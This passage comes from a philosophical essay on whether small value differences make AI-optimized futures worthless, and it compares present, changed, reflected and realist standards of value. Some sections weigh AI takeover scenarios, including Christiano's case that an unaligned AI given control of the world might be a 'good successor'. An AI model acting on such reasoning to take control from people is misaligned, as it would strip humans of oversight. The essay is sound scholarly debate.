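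Beck points out that the same principles count against the Russian. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the landowner's inheritance, because on Parfit's view one self can't bind another by a promise. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be bound by her younger self's promise. The husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories, projects and character traits, so he may keep some right to release her. Beck adds that if a change of self is like death, the wife has become a widow and her marriage vows have lapsed.

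His objection matters for a future governed by changed values. If our successors will be so different that we needn't respect their wishes, we can hardly claim the universe's resources on the grounds that this is *our* future. But if they are continuous enough with us for it to be our future, we have some reason to respect their change of mind. A defender of the original values needs a different reason to bind them, like the Russian's reason that the peasants need the land, regardless of which of his selves is deciding.

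Parfit's later argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) also shifts attention away from who holds which values. He compares a person's life to the history of a nation. A nation's existence involves nothing beyond its citizens and what they do together on their territory, which makes it more plausible to care about the citizens than about the nation itself. Similarly, if a person's existence involves only connected physical and mental events, it becomes more plausible to care more about the quality of experiences and less about whose they are. Parfit claims only that this view becomes more plausible, and he leaves open by how much. Applied to the long-term future, his argument makes it less important whether our successors still count as "us" and more important what they experience.

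Someone could also care what their later selves become without treating them as the same self. In a discussion at the *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society* (2020), Rachel Cooper compared the fear of becoming corrupt with the worry that one's children might. She suggested that parents may worry because they are partly responsible for who their children become. We would be partly responsible in the same way for any minds we created, however little they resembled us.

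*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) gives the later self much more weight. It considers a person who would prefer being single if married and being married if single. Whichever option they choose, they will wish for the other, so a choice that shapes your preferences needn't lead you to approve of it. The 100% score in the case of the future came from optimization, which is absent here. Bykvist argues that, from the standpoint of self-interest, what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, and how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant.

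Extending this from one person to a civilization is a large step, but if we do, our distaste for a future we will never live in no longer counts. The changed values gain some authority, but they no longer all rank equally. A future that its inhabitants love is better than one they barely tolerate, and a paperclip galaxy where nobody feels anything gains nothing by matching its optimizer's goal. The drugged prisoners remain a problem, because if all that counts is how people feel about their lives while leading them, the easiest way to improve a life may be to change how the person feels about it.

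Richard Pettigrew looks for a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate that summarizes his book of the same name. Someone who doesn't much want to be a parent may know that adopting a child would make them value parenthood above almost everything. Pettigrew proposes that they think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the collective and will later pass that power to a future self. It has a duty to give some weight to future selves' values, because the decision affects them, and perhaps also to the values of past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. It may be allowed to give its own values a little extra weight. Pettigrew says these duties don't determine exact weights, and he thinks the same problem arises for societies that try to shape humanity's far future.

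The invented futures from the beginning show what his proposal could imply. By the original values, Future A (varied, joyful lives) scored 100 and Future B (endless repetition) scored 1, while the changed values gave B 100. Suppose that A's inhabitants hold the original values and B's hold the changed ones, and that we judge each future partly by our present values and partly by its inhabitants' values, with a weight *w* on the inhabitants. A scores 100 for any *w*, since present people and its inhabitants agree about it. B scores

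$$(1-w)\times 1 + w\times 100 = 1 + 99w.$$

With equal weights, B scores about 50. That is a heavy loss, but hardly "almost nothing of worth", and A is still the better choice. (The sum assumes that 100 means the same thing on both scales, which the case doesn't guarantee.)

The result depends heavily on *w*. A long future would contain vastly more minds than the present does. If each mind's values counted equally, *w* would be very close to 1 and B would score almost 100, so the standard would again be one that a strong optimizer can hardly fail. Giving the present a fixed share avoids this, but requires a reason why a small early generation should keep that share. Pettigrew's reason for giving weight to past selves might help, because our successors could owe us something for sacrifices that made their world possible. However, nothing guarantees that an optimizer running on the changed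 values would act on that obligation.

### Caring about other minds without obeying them

We can give weight to what other minds want without using their values to judge what a future is worth. We may care whether they are happy, or whether they get what they want. We are then still judging the future by the original values, and the satisfaction of the changed values is one of the things we count.

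Suppose the original values give 60% of their score to particular goods such as novelty and 40% to whether other minds are satisfied. Future B has very little novelty but is full of satisfied beings, so it might score 1 on the particular goods and 100 on satisfaction. Its total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100, or 40.6 out of 100. If B's optimizer feels nothing and has left nobody else alive, and we care only about satisfaction that someone feels, the total falls to 0.6. We can also refuse to count some kinds of satisfaction, such as a sadist's pleasure in torture, because how much the changed values count depends on the original values.

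Soares argues for much the same distinction in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He would consider it a win if the future were full of strange artificial or alien minds having fun in ways he struggled to understand. He distinguishes narrow desires, like his own preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate, from broad ones, like the wish that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds should have their alien satisfactions. But the broad desires are still human values. If we wish an alien ant-queen well, that doesn't make her wish us well in return. He argues that an AI will care about others in this way only if someone works out how to make it do so, and he doesn't think we are on track to manage that. He expects AIs to make the future bleak, without "fun or wonder of any sort".

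So Soares can accept the fragility claim without insisting that a good future contain humans doing human things. But he does need a prediction about what kind of minds the AIs that took over would have, because if they were conscious and had rich lives, he would rate their future, by his own values, far higher than a galaxy of paperclips.

In 2018, five years before Soares's essay, Christiano considered which unaligned AIs, meaning those that aren't trying to do what their makers want, would meet such a standard. He called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. Christiano sets this threshold by his own values, and the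 AI's approval of what it does doesn't help it meet the threshold.

He separated the question of whether an AI's welfare matters from the question of whether we should be happy for it to do whatever it chooses, which sympathetic people might confuse. An AI could deserve kind treatment and still want to do something dreadful with the galaxies. He noted that optimists tend to compare AIs to children, but one could as easily compare them to corporations and picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space, maximizing profit or some remnant of that goal. He also worried that companies would design AIs to seem sympathetic, which would make people who doubted that the AIs' goals had any value look like monsters.

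Even so, he thought an unaligned AI could be a good successor. His main reason was the golden rule. He wanted to help people who could offer him nothing in return, largely because he would want the same from them, and he had similar intuitions about aliens. An unaligned AI might be in a similar position to an alien civilization, where we hold the power only because we got here first.

He developed this with a thought experiment he called "completely insane". A civilization simulates evolution until intelligent life appears, then lets the simulated beings out and gives them control of the real world. If every civilization did this, they would in effect swap homes, which might be better than each of them running a 10% risk of extinction. Less generous civilizations could exploit the arrangement by accepting new worlds without giving up their own. To prevent this, the simulators would test whether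 the beings would make the same offer to others, and release only those who would. Much of the benefit comes from reciprocity, because beings like us might receive control somewhere else, and this could make handing over control worthwhile even if the local result were mediocre by our values.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build aligned ones. He thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, even to an unaligned one that was probably good, because the aligned AI would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

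People disagree partly because they imagine different AIs. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later post that takes up Christiano's question, traces the belief that unaligned futures have very little value to a stereotype of AIs as paperclip maximizers or beings with random preferences. That criticism of the stereotype is fair, but imagining AIs that want something more interesting than paperclips doesn't show that actual AIs would. The disagreement also depends on what our concern for other minds covers. A commenter on Soares's essay loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of his resources to end it, yet wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. Someone like him would treat the inhabitants of Future B kindly if they existed, but might see little reason to create them.

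### Values that leave room for others

The changed values may also include some concern for us. If the optimizer that steers the future wants other agents to run their own lives, small differences in its other values may do less harm. People with the original values would keep part of the world and could shape it as they liked. If value is proportional to resources, leaving them a tenth of everything would preserve at least about 10% of the possible value by their standard, even if the rest is worthless to them. This could work even with a powerful, fully committed optimizer, since it could put enormous effort into protecting other agents' independence.

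In his exchange with Soares, Christiano defends a very modest version. He says that humans care a little about what powerless creatures want and that an AI might too, so he objects to the confident prediction that AIs would kill everyone just to use their atoms. He imagines aliens wondering, before humans arrive, whether humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. For the people concerned, that could be the difference between death and a good life. But if worth is proportional to resources, it would add only a trillionth to the retained share, so an AI could spare everyone on Earth and the fragility claim could still be true.

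Respect for autonomy might itself be fragile. Soares doubts that humans have it in the pure form that Christiano describes. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but he would rather spend the money on satisfying them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He also thinks that granting people's wishes before they are wise can easily ruin them, since teenagers might permanently commit to foolish philosophies. Another commenter objects that words like "agent", "weak" and "preferences" contain many hidden assumptions, and he wouldn't rely on them under strong optimization. He expects that an AI that cared about something like humans might prefer some idealized version of them to the people who exist.

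Christiano replies that most people who found that a creature hated their "help" would try something else. He says that respecting preferences usually involves ideas like self-determination, and that you don't need a perfect theory of what someone would want after long reflection to avoid killing them. Another participant adds that a helper who is afraid of getting it wrong can simply leave the aliens alone. This is a good answer when the two sides can talk and the helper is willing to listen. Leaving someone alone also takes less knowledge of their values than improving their life does. But the answer depends on the helper continuing to care about the people it is dealing with as its own values develop.

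One commenter thinks it would. He argues that an AI with any trace of kindness wouldn't put itself through changes that it could predict would horrify it, so it would steer towards something recognizably kind. The commenter who distrusts those words under strong optimization answers that he expects the AI's reflection to horrify him, because the AI wouldn't share all his preferences about how to reflect. He doesn't expect either the AI or himself to be horrified by their own reflection. He is already horrified by where careful thinking has led some people, who now care only about pleasure and suffering and are quite comfortable with that.

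## Judging by the values reflection would reach

Almost everyone thinks their present values could be improved. People regret what they wanted last year, wish they were less jealous, and sometimes notice that two of their moral beliefs can't both be true. If we judge the future by people's original values, we judge it by these faults too. It seems better to use the values people would have after correcting the faults, because they want these corrections.

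In an essay on idealized values, Carlsmith invents several people whose values need different kinds of correction. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without feelings. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Giovanni thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away, even though he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. We can tell each of them that something has gone wrong without appealing to values they don't hold.

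The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if your disapproval of something is enough to make it wrong for you, your moral views can't be mistaken, so you are already as discerning as you could ever be and have no reason to reflect. We face the same problem if we use either the original values as they stand or the changed values as the final standard. If we use reflected values instead, both the original and the changed values can be mistaken.

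By this standard, whether value is fragile depends on what people would value after thinking things through. Nobody has finished that thinking, so anyone who uses the standard has to say what it would involve.

### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. The same kind of observer judges for everyone. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is impartial and calm, and has consistent views.

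Most later theories started from a particular person's desires. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton asked instead what your fully informed self would want for you as you actually are. This can differ from what that self would want for itself, since someone who knew every street in a city would have no use for a map but would still want you to carry one. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), identified values with what we would desire to desire if we imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) tied reasons for action to what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and he argued that fully rational people would agree.

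If Firth or Smith is right, reflection would lead us all to the same judgment of any given future. On Brandt's theory, the same future could be highly valuable by your corrected values and close to worthless by mine.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes giving an AI the goal of acting on the values people would reach on reflection. It starts with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants, and Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B. To extend this to humanity, a very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed with one another.

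Yudkowsky preferred this to giving the machine a list of moral principles because he thought human psychology contained hundreds of drives. Ten principles might roughly cover ten of them, and the machine would ignore everything else people care about. The proposal was partly a response to the worry behind the fragility claim, because nobody would have to write down everything humans value if a machine could work it out by studying human minds.

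The extrapolation corrects mistakes about boxes, but it also settles conflicts within a person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. Most people would agree, but the facts about Fred don't establish this without a judgement that his belief about hatred represents him better than his hatred does.

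Yudkowsky realized that extrapolation could take people far from their current wishes. He defined "distance" as how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, ranging from wishes they would readily agree with to wishes they would find incomprehensible. He wanted distance to weaken positive instructions faster than warnings. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes.

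He declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He now thought he had confused describing a pleasant future with finding a procedure for learning what people want, and that rules like the one about cheesecake belonged mainly to the description. He kept extrapolation as a first step, which might lead people to choose a quite different arrangement.

### Why correct desires at all?

If wanting something is what makes it good, it is puzzling that we should consult wants that nobody actually has. Enoch (2005) raises this challenge in *Why idealize?*, and Sobel (2009) summarizes it and tries to answer it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Enoch compares correcting desires to repairing a watch. We keep the battery charged because there is a correct time that the watch should match. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, correcting our desires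 makes obvious sense if they are supposed to track value that exists independently of them. Enoch thinks that philosophers who reject such value have no good reason for the correction and add it to avoid embarrassing answers. He allows that philosophers who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value are in a better position.

Sobel replies that there is a fact for the correction to track, but it concerns what the options would be like, not which of them is good. The organisers of a careful ice-cream tasting can vary the order of the flavours and have tasters cleanse their palates between them without any opinion about which flavour a taster ought to prefer. If you want something only because you misunderstand it, in a sense you want what you falsely imagine it to be, not the thing itself. Sobel also doubts that anyone idealizes to get answers they have already chosen, since it is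 notoriously hard to predict what a fully informed person would want.

This is a good reason to correct misinformation, but a weaker reason to add the other conditions philosophers propose, such as empathy, calm or a wish to resolve every inconsistency. An angry person, for example, may fully understand what revenge would be like.

Sobel's answer also relies on a person being able to know what every option would be like, which may be impossible. Sobel, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each made versions of this objection in articles published between 1988 and 1995. In Sobel's example, to compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would need to experience each of them as a first kiss, which you can do only once. Wiping your memory between kisses wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever compares the kisses would have to remember them all. Velleman pointed out that the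 same facts can move people differently depending on how they picture or describe them. Rosati argued that a person's character affects what they can appreciate, so someone able to appreciate every possible life might be too unlike you for their preferences to settle what is good for you.

One reply is to stop looking for a single perfect judge. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, argues that Yudkowsky's proposal is about how to find out what is valuable, not about what makes it valuable. An AI could therefore consult many imperfect versions of a person, each with some of the relevant experience, and let them bargain as members of a parliament would. This might be a sensible way to build an AI, but the parliament can only help us find out what a future is worth if something else determines its worth. If the parliament's decision determines it,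 we need to know why these members and voting rules are the right ones.

### Who chooses the procedure?

An idealization procedure $P$ takes the original values $V_0$ and produces reflected values $P(V_0)$. Many processes produce new values from old ones, including brain injury and cult indoctrination, so we need a standard for choosing among them. We can use the values people have before the procedure or the values they would have after it, but both choices cause problems.

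Carlsmith explains why humans can't avoid the choice. If a paperclip maximizer's goal were written in one separate part of its program, we could make it better informed and more intelligent without changing its values. But people's beliefs, desires and habits of thought are mixed together, and the procedure is supposed to sort them out. We can't pick a procedure by checking that it preserves people's true values, because on this theory their true values are whatever the procedure produces.

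Suppose people use their original values to choose how they reflect. The reflected values then have a real claim to authority, because people asked for the corrections that produced them. Yudkowsky proposes this when he says that our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". However, the faults that made us distrust the original values can also affect the choice of procedure. Someone might want to reflect only in ways that protect a comforting falsehood. Someone else might happily expose themselves to an argument or an image that leaves them unable to think clearly. Many people have no settled view about how they should reflect, or have one that changes with what they have recently read.

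It's also unclear why our wishes about how to reflect should overrule our other wishes. Harriet wants to see her colleague suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire, but the second desire doesn't take priority just because it is about the first. We may also lose faith in a procedure because of the conclusions it reaches. If you find that your favourite method of moral reasoning would make you stop caring about your friends, you may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the method.

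Yudkowsky's own proposal keeps some of this power to reject results. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a now-defunct wiki, considers a case where the procedure finds no sense in which most people, if they knew more, would still want not to be eaten by a paperclip maximizer. It advises suspecting that the designers chose a silly procedure. That is sensible, but it means we use our present judgement to check the results of reflection as well as to start it. The stranger a result looks, the more likely we are to treat it as a fault in the procedure, even if it is a real discovery.

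We could instead require that people, judging by their reflected values, approve of the procedure that led to those values. Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass. If someone brainwashes you into valuing only paperclips, you may be glad of the brainwashing, because it led you to pursue the only thing that now seems worth pursuing. In the invented example from the start, both the people who keep their love of novelty after reflection and those who drop it may well approve of how they reflected. Future B, the blissful moment repeated forever, has a retained share of 5% by the first group's values and 100% by the second's, and the groups' approval doesn't help us choose between these figures.

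Adding more checks to a process of reflection doesn't settle which process to use. Suppose ten copies of you think about a question for a thousand years, and another ten copies check each step for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another set of copies to check the checkers. In practice we would stop when we were satisfied, but a longer process might have reached a different answer. If the result is supposed to *define* what is valuable, we need a reason why the process that stops there is the right one.

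Full information seems like a neutral procedure, because the facts are the same whoever is choosing. Carlsmith considers it the most appealing candidate for one, but he has several doubts. The order in which you learn the facts could affect what you end up valuing, even if you eventually learn them all. Knowing every fact also wouldn't settle how to weigh two things you want for their own sake. Someone who can't decide between honesty and kindness may still be undecided after learning everything about both.

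The person who knew everything might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny machines. The light carries out computations whose point this larger self can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith. He says they are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He warns that choosing the alternative, a world of puppies playing in the grass, would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether this advice comes from his wiser self or from something now little better than a paperclip maximizer.

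### When reflection does what an error would have done

According to the fragility argument, a small change in values is dangerous, and reflection can change values too. In the invented example, people who lose their love of novelty through reflection come to prefer Future B, which the copying error also produced and which is worth only 1% by the original values. If we call the error a catastrophe and the reflection an improvement, the difference must lie in how the change came about.

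Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes reflection that changes someone's values from reflection that only reveals them. She counts a change as genuine only if the person could, in the relevant sense, have taken a different path. Otherwise, it may be better to say that a value they already held has unfolded. In her example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist or might decide that only a powerful state can keep violence down. The early hatred of violence is compatible with both views, so it doesn't determine which one the child will reach.

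Ammann argues that this must happen often, because people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered. It would be odd to claim that a person already has hidden values about things they can't yet conceive of. If she is right, long reflection will produce some values that the original ones didn't settle. A defender could reply that reflection merely fills gaps, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to include misleading silences. But Ammann counts this as a real change too, since the person could have refined their idea of honesty in another direction. Dropping novelty does more than fill a gap, because it removes something people cared about.

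One way to separate correction from replacement is to allow only changes that remove factual errors. This works well for Alfred, who will stop worrying about the puppy's happiness when he learns that it has no feelings, but will still care about creatures that can be happy. The test gives a less obvious answer about novelty, because people may dislike Future B for different reasons. Someone who wrongly pictures its inhabitants as bored could drop the objection after learning the truth. Someone else may know that they would never be bored and still think that a life containing one moment is a poor one. No fact about the inhabitants' feelings would show this person to be mistaken.

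The second person might learn that a dislike of repetition helped our ancestors to survive, but this needn't correct anything they believed about Future B. Evolution also gave us our love for our children, and few people would give that up on learning where it came from. If we let an unflattering origin discredit one value but not another, we must be relying on some further judgement about which values we should keep.

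We could instead require that the person endorse each step as they take it. This rules out the blow to the head, but it still allows drift. Suppose someone's concern for novelty falls by 5% at each step, and each time they consider the change small and reasonable. After sixty steps, less than 5% of the original concern is left ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). The person might have refused at the start if they had known where they would end up. We could let the person at the start veto the final result, but that would make the original values the standard again.

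Carlsmith's example of a novel shows that even a single step can be hard to judge. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, yet it regularly turns readers into egoists, who care only about themselves. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but she knows that after reading it she would regard it as an education. Even though she can predict both reactions exactly, she may still not know whether to read it.

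In the next essay of the series, Ammann herself proposes looking at whether the process of change was legitimate. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A website's recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another until he is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between. She suggests that the most important factors are how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it.

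This explains what is wrong with the cult without criticizing jazz. It also explains how a copying error differs from reflection, since nobody directs a copying error or has a chance to stop it. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and accepts that it would sometimes rule out changes with good results. In a discussion of the proposal, she says it would be illegitimate to press a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out.

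Someone whose values changed legitimately has no complaint about how they changed, but that doesn't make the new values a better standard than the old ones. Two people could start with the same love of novelty and reflect freely and carefully, and only one of them might keep it. They would then disagree completely about Future B, though neither had been manipulated or had wronged the other. To get a single verdict, we would need a reason to think that legitimate reflection leads everyone to the same values, or a way to choose between the different values it produces.

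### Advisers instead of a final authority

Carlsmith says that a theory of this kind was something like his best guess about ethics, but he concludes that it probably can't supply a privileged standard of value unless some strong factual assumptions hold. He thinks you can still make mistakes about how to get what you already value. You can also choose how much to trust the conclusions of various procedures or imagined versions of yourself, though he thinks none of these versions has authority over you until you grant it.

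Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self. Even if the friend would become cruel under conditions he had thought ideal, this is just another fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith thinks that people partly create their values by making such choices, but admits he hasn't worked out how a choice can be more than arbitrary if there is no standard for it to meet.

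Reflection can still be a useful test of fragility. Carlsmith notes that a standard can be vague and still give clear answers, just as some people are definitely bald although nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. He thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing helium. Presumably few of them would want a galaxy of paperclips either. If almost every plausible way of reflecting leads a person to reject the paperclips, they can say, without picking one procedure, that the paperclips would be nearly worthless by their reflected values. They can't say the same about Future B, because careful people might end up disagreeing about that kind of future.

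Some people would defer to reflection even where its results are uncertain. They reason that if all good procedures for reflection give the same result, we would lose a great deal by ignoring it, and if the results differ, there is no right answer to miss. One of Carlsmith's readers objects that this makes sense only for people whose values are still unsettled, since someone with firm convictions also has something to lose by deferring.

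In the invented example, a person who is sure that novelty matters gets Future B if they defer and reflection drops novelty. They then lose 99% of the attainable worth by the values they hold now. If they refuse to defer, they get Future A, with its varied and joyful lives, which retains 55% of the attainable worth by the values they would have reached. Refusing looks like the smaller loss, but the two percentages come from different scales, and the person would need another standard to compare them.

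## Judging by an independent standard, or by no privileged one

If careful reflection leaves two people disagreeing about Future B, the blissful moment repeated forever, a standard that belonged to neither of them could settle the matter. Moral realists believe such a standard exists, because they think the basic facts about what is good don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Others think no such standard exists, so the future has one worth by the first person's values and another by the second's, and neither is its real worth.

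### Worth that depends on nobody

For a realist, the E in the retained share is the true value function, whatever that turns out to be. The complaint of circularity no longer applies, because the standard doesn't depend on what anyone happens to value. A strong optimizer doesn't score 100% just by getting what it wants, and people with the original values can't condemn a change just because it departs from those values.

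But the fragility argument then applies to human values too. If the right values don't depend on us, ours probably only approximate them, and a future that carried out our wishes perfectly might be another near miss.

Suppose again that there are ten units of resources to divide, this time among joy, novelty and a third good that no human has ever cared about. Under human values, total value is joy multiplied by novelty, and the third good adds nothing, so an optimizer guided by them produces five units of joy and five of novelty. Under the changed values, only joy matters, so an optimizer guided by them produces ten units of joy. How much value each future retains depends on which standard is true.

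| True standard | Future by human values | Future by changed values |
|---|---|---|
| joy × novelty | 100% | 0% |
| joy alone | 50% | 100% |
| joy × novelty × third good | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, the usual story, human values are right and the copying error is a disaster. If joy alone matters, the error was a correction, and preventing it would have lost half of the attainable worth. In the bottom row, the truth is fragile and humans are missing a piece of it, so the future is worth the same whichever optimizer wins. A realist therefore can't infer "this AI's future would be worthless" from "this AI's values differ slightly from ours" without also claiming that our values are right, or that whatever they get wrong does little harm.

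Realists can hope that people will discover what they are missing. Reflection would then track an independent truth about value, as a watch tracks the time in Enoch's comparison. But a machine might work out that joy matters and still go on making paperclips, unless something about that truth, or about the machine, led it to act on what it had learned.

### The Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) bears on how close a realist should expect human values to be to the true standard. Street argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and asks realists how that influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

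Realists might say that evolution shaped our values in ways that had nothing to do with evaluative truth. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if our values had ended up anywhere near that truth. Or they might say that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp evaluative truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because a simpler explanation is available. Creatures that care for their young leave more descendants, whether or not caring for the young is good.

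The dilemma is worse for a realist who also accepts the fragility claim. Ordinary realists need our values to be only roughly right, but if small errors are fatal under extreme optimization, a process that didn't select for moral truth would have had to give us exactly the right values. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar argument about machines when they point out that natural selection gave humans a taste for ice cream and contraception. A realist has to consider whether human morality departs from the true standard in the way that a taste for ice cream departs from reproductive success.

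Still, an unflattering origin doesn't show that a value is mistaken. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could be true by luck, but you no longer have a justification for it. Street's argument likewise leaves us without a good reason to believe any particular figure, including 0%, for how much of the attainable worth the best human future retains.

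Suppose you give the top row in the table an 80% chance of being true and each of the others 10%. The expected share is 85% for the future guided by human values and 10% for the future guided by changed values. If you then accept the debunking argument and conclude that you have no idea which row is true, you give each a third, and the shares become 50% and about 33%. You still prefer the human future, but much less strongly, and other rows could reverse the preference. This calculation treats 1% under one moral theory as equal to 1% under another. Dale and Saad note that such comparisons are a known difficulty for the approach, but its rivals have problems too. Under one rival, you simply follow the theory you find most credible, so your doubts make no difference until you find another theory more credible.

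Realists often reply to Street with a third-factor explanation, such as the one Enoch gives in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favored creatures that valued what helped them survive, so it pushed people towards valuing something that really is good. Neither the truth nor the belief caused the other, but the goodness of survival connects them, so their agreement is not a coincidence.

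One objection is that the belief that survival is good is among the beliefs whose origin is in question. Enoch can answer that nobody can check the reliability of all their beliefs of some kind without relying on any of them. This may be right, and it resembles Yudkowsky's defence of examining the mind you have with the mind you have. But it means that realism removes the circularity from what makes a future good, while our reasons for thinking a future is good remain circular. Also, a push towards survival makes our values correlate with the true ones in ordinary life, but that correlation may fail in extreme conditions (extremal Goodhart). The reply therefore gives realists much less reason to trust human judgement with the galaxies than to trust it today.

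### What debunking would mean for an AI's values

Dale and Saad apply these arguments to the problem of aligning AI systems with appropriate values. They begin with a very ambitious argument, which they don't endorse, that human values are so far off track that we have no way to correct them. If it succeeded, we couldn't even make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't help, because the judgement that it ought to do so is also a human value judgement, so the argument undermines it too.

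They point out that a debunking argument can matter even if it is wrong. An engineer might have correct values but misleading evidence that evolution has debunked them. Intuitively, they say, it isn't true that she should build those values into her system.

Most debunking arguments are more modest. Some target only particular values, such as egoism, the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals, and leave room for correction. The arguments also differ in how large an error they suggest. Dale and Saad distinguish beliefs that are wrong in ways of immense moral importance from beliefs that draw some boundaries in slightly the wrong places. They think that in the second case, an AI with our values might not get morality exactly right but still produce tolerable results.

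The strict fragility claim denies this. Dale and Saad also call it a familiar point in AI safety that even slight mistakes in the goals of a sufficiently powerful AI could easily be catastrophic. Their two remarks are compatible if the tolerable cases involve limited optimization, or if small errors lose little value by the true standard. Without one of those conditions, a shallow moral error may preserve little more value than a deep one.

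Street responds to the dilemma by giving up realism for constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual attitudes. It might seem that evolution can't debunk values that our attitudes help to make correct. We don't worry that evolution has misled us about etiquette, since we accept that different attitudes would have produced different manners.

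Dale and Saad doubt that adopting constructivism avoids the problem of evolutionary debunking. Constructivism is itself a theory about morality, and evolution may have misled us about such theories too. Debunking can also affect particular values even if constructivism is true. Suppose that moral facts are whatever people would settle on after reflecting with full information, and that someone who believes wasting food is always wrong would drop that belief on learning its evolutionary history. Then evidence of that history counts against the belief. They add that making alignment easier is not a reason to accept constructivism, since a theory isn't false merely because it makes a problem intractable.

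They also worry about an AI that works through debunking arguments for itself. An AI that never saw these arguments in training might encounter them later and change its values. One trained to accept every such argument might quickly abandon values its makers wanted it to keep. They recommend that an AI err towards changing its values too little, because accepting a bad argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while people can correct an overly cautious one. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. This proposal is deliberately biased towards inaction, so it suits decisions that can wait.

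### Fragility between two agents

Someone who doubts that there is an independent standard can still state the fragility claim without favoring any standard. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith considers two agents, A and B, whose reflected values differ slightly. His version of the claim is that we should by default expect a future optimized very intensely for A's reflected values to be quite low in value by the standard of B's. He separates this from the claim that slightly different people would reach different values on reflection.

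Carlsmith then offers a revised version that leaves out reflection and compares two slightly different value systems. If an AI fills the galaxy with paperclips, it makes no difference to us that it would have preferred staples after more thought. But unreflective values may contradict themselves, and then it's unclear what optimizing for them would involve. He suggests one could limit the claim to coherent value systems.

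Let $s_B(A)$ be the retained share of the future that A would choose, measured by B's values. By definition, $s_A(A) = s_B(B) = 1$. The fragility claim is that $s_B(A)$ is usually close to zero when A and B differ a little and the optimization is extreme.

If A differs slightly from B, then B differs slightly from A, so a claim about every pair of slightly different agents would have to hold in both directions. Carlsmith's claim is only about what to expect by default, so it allows exceptions, and in some of them the claim fails in only one direction.

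Suppose A wants as many paperclips as possible and B wants at least one. B is perfectly happy with A's future, but A gets almost nothing from B's, which may contain only one paperclip.

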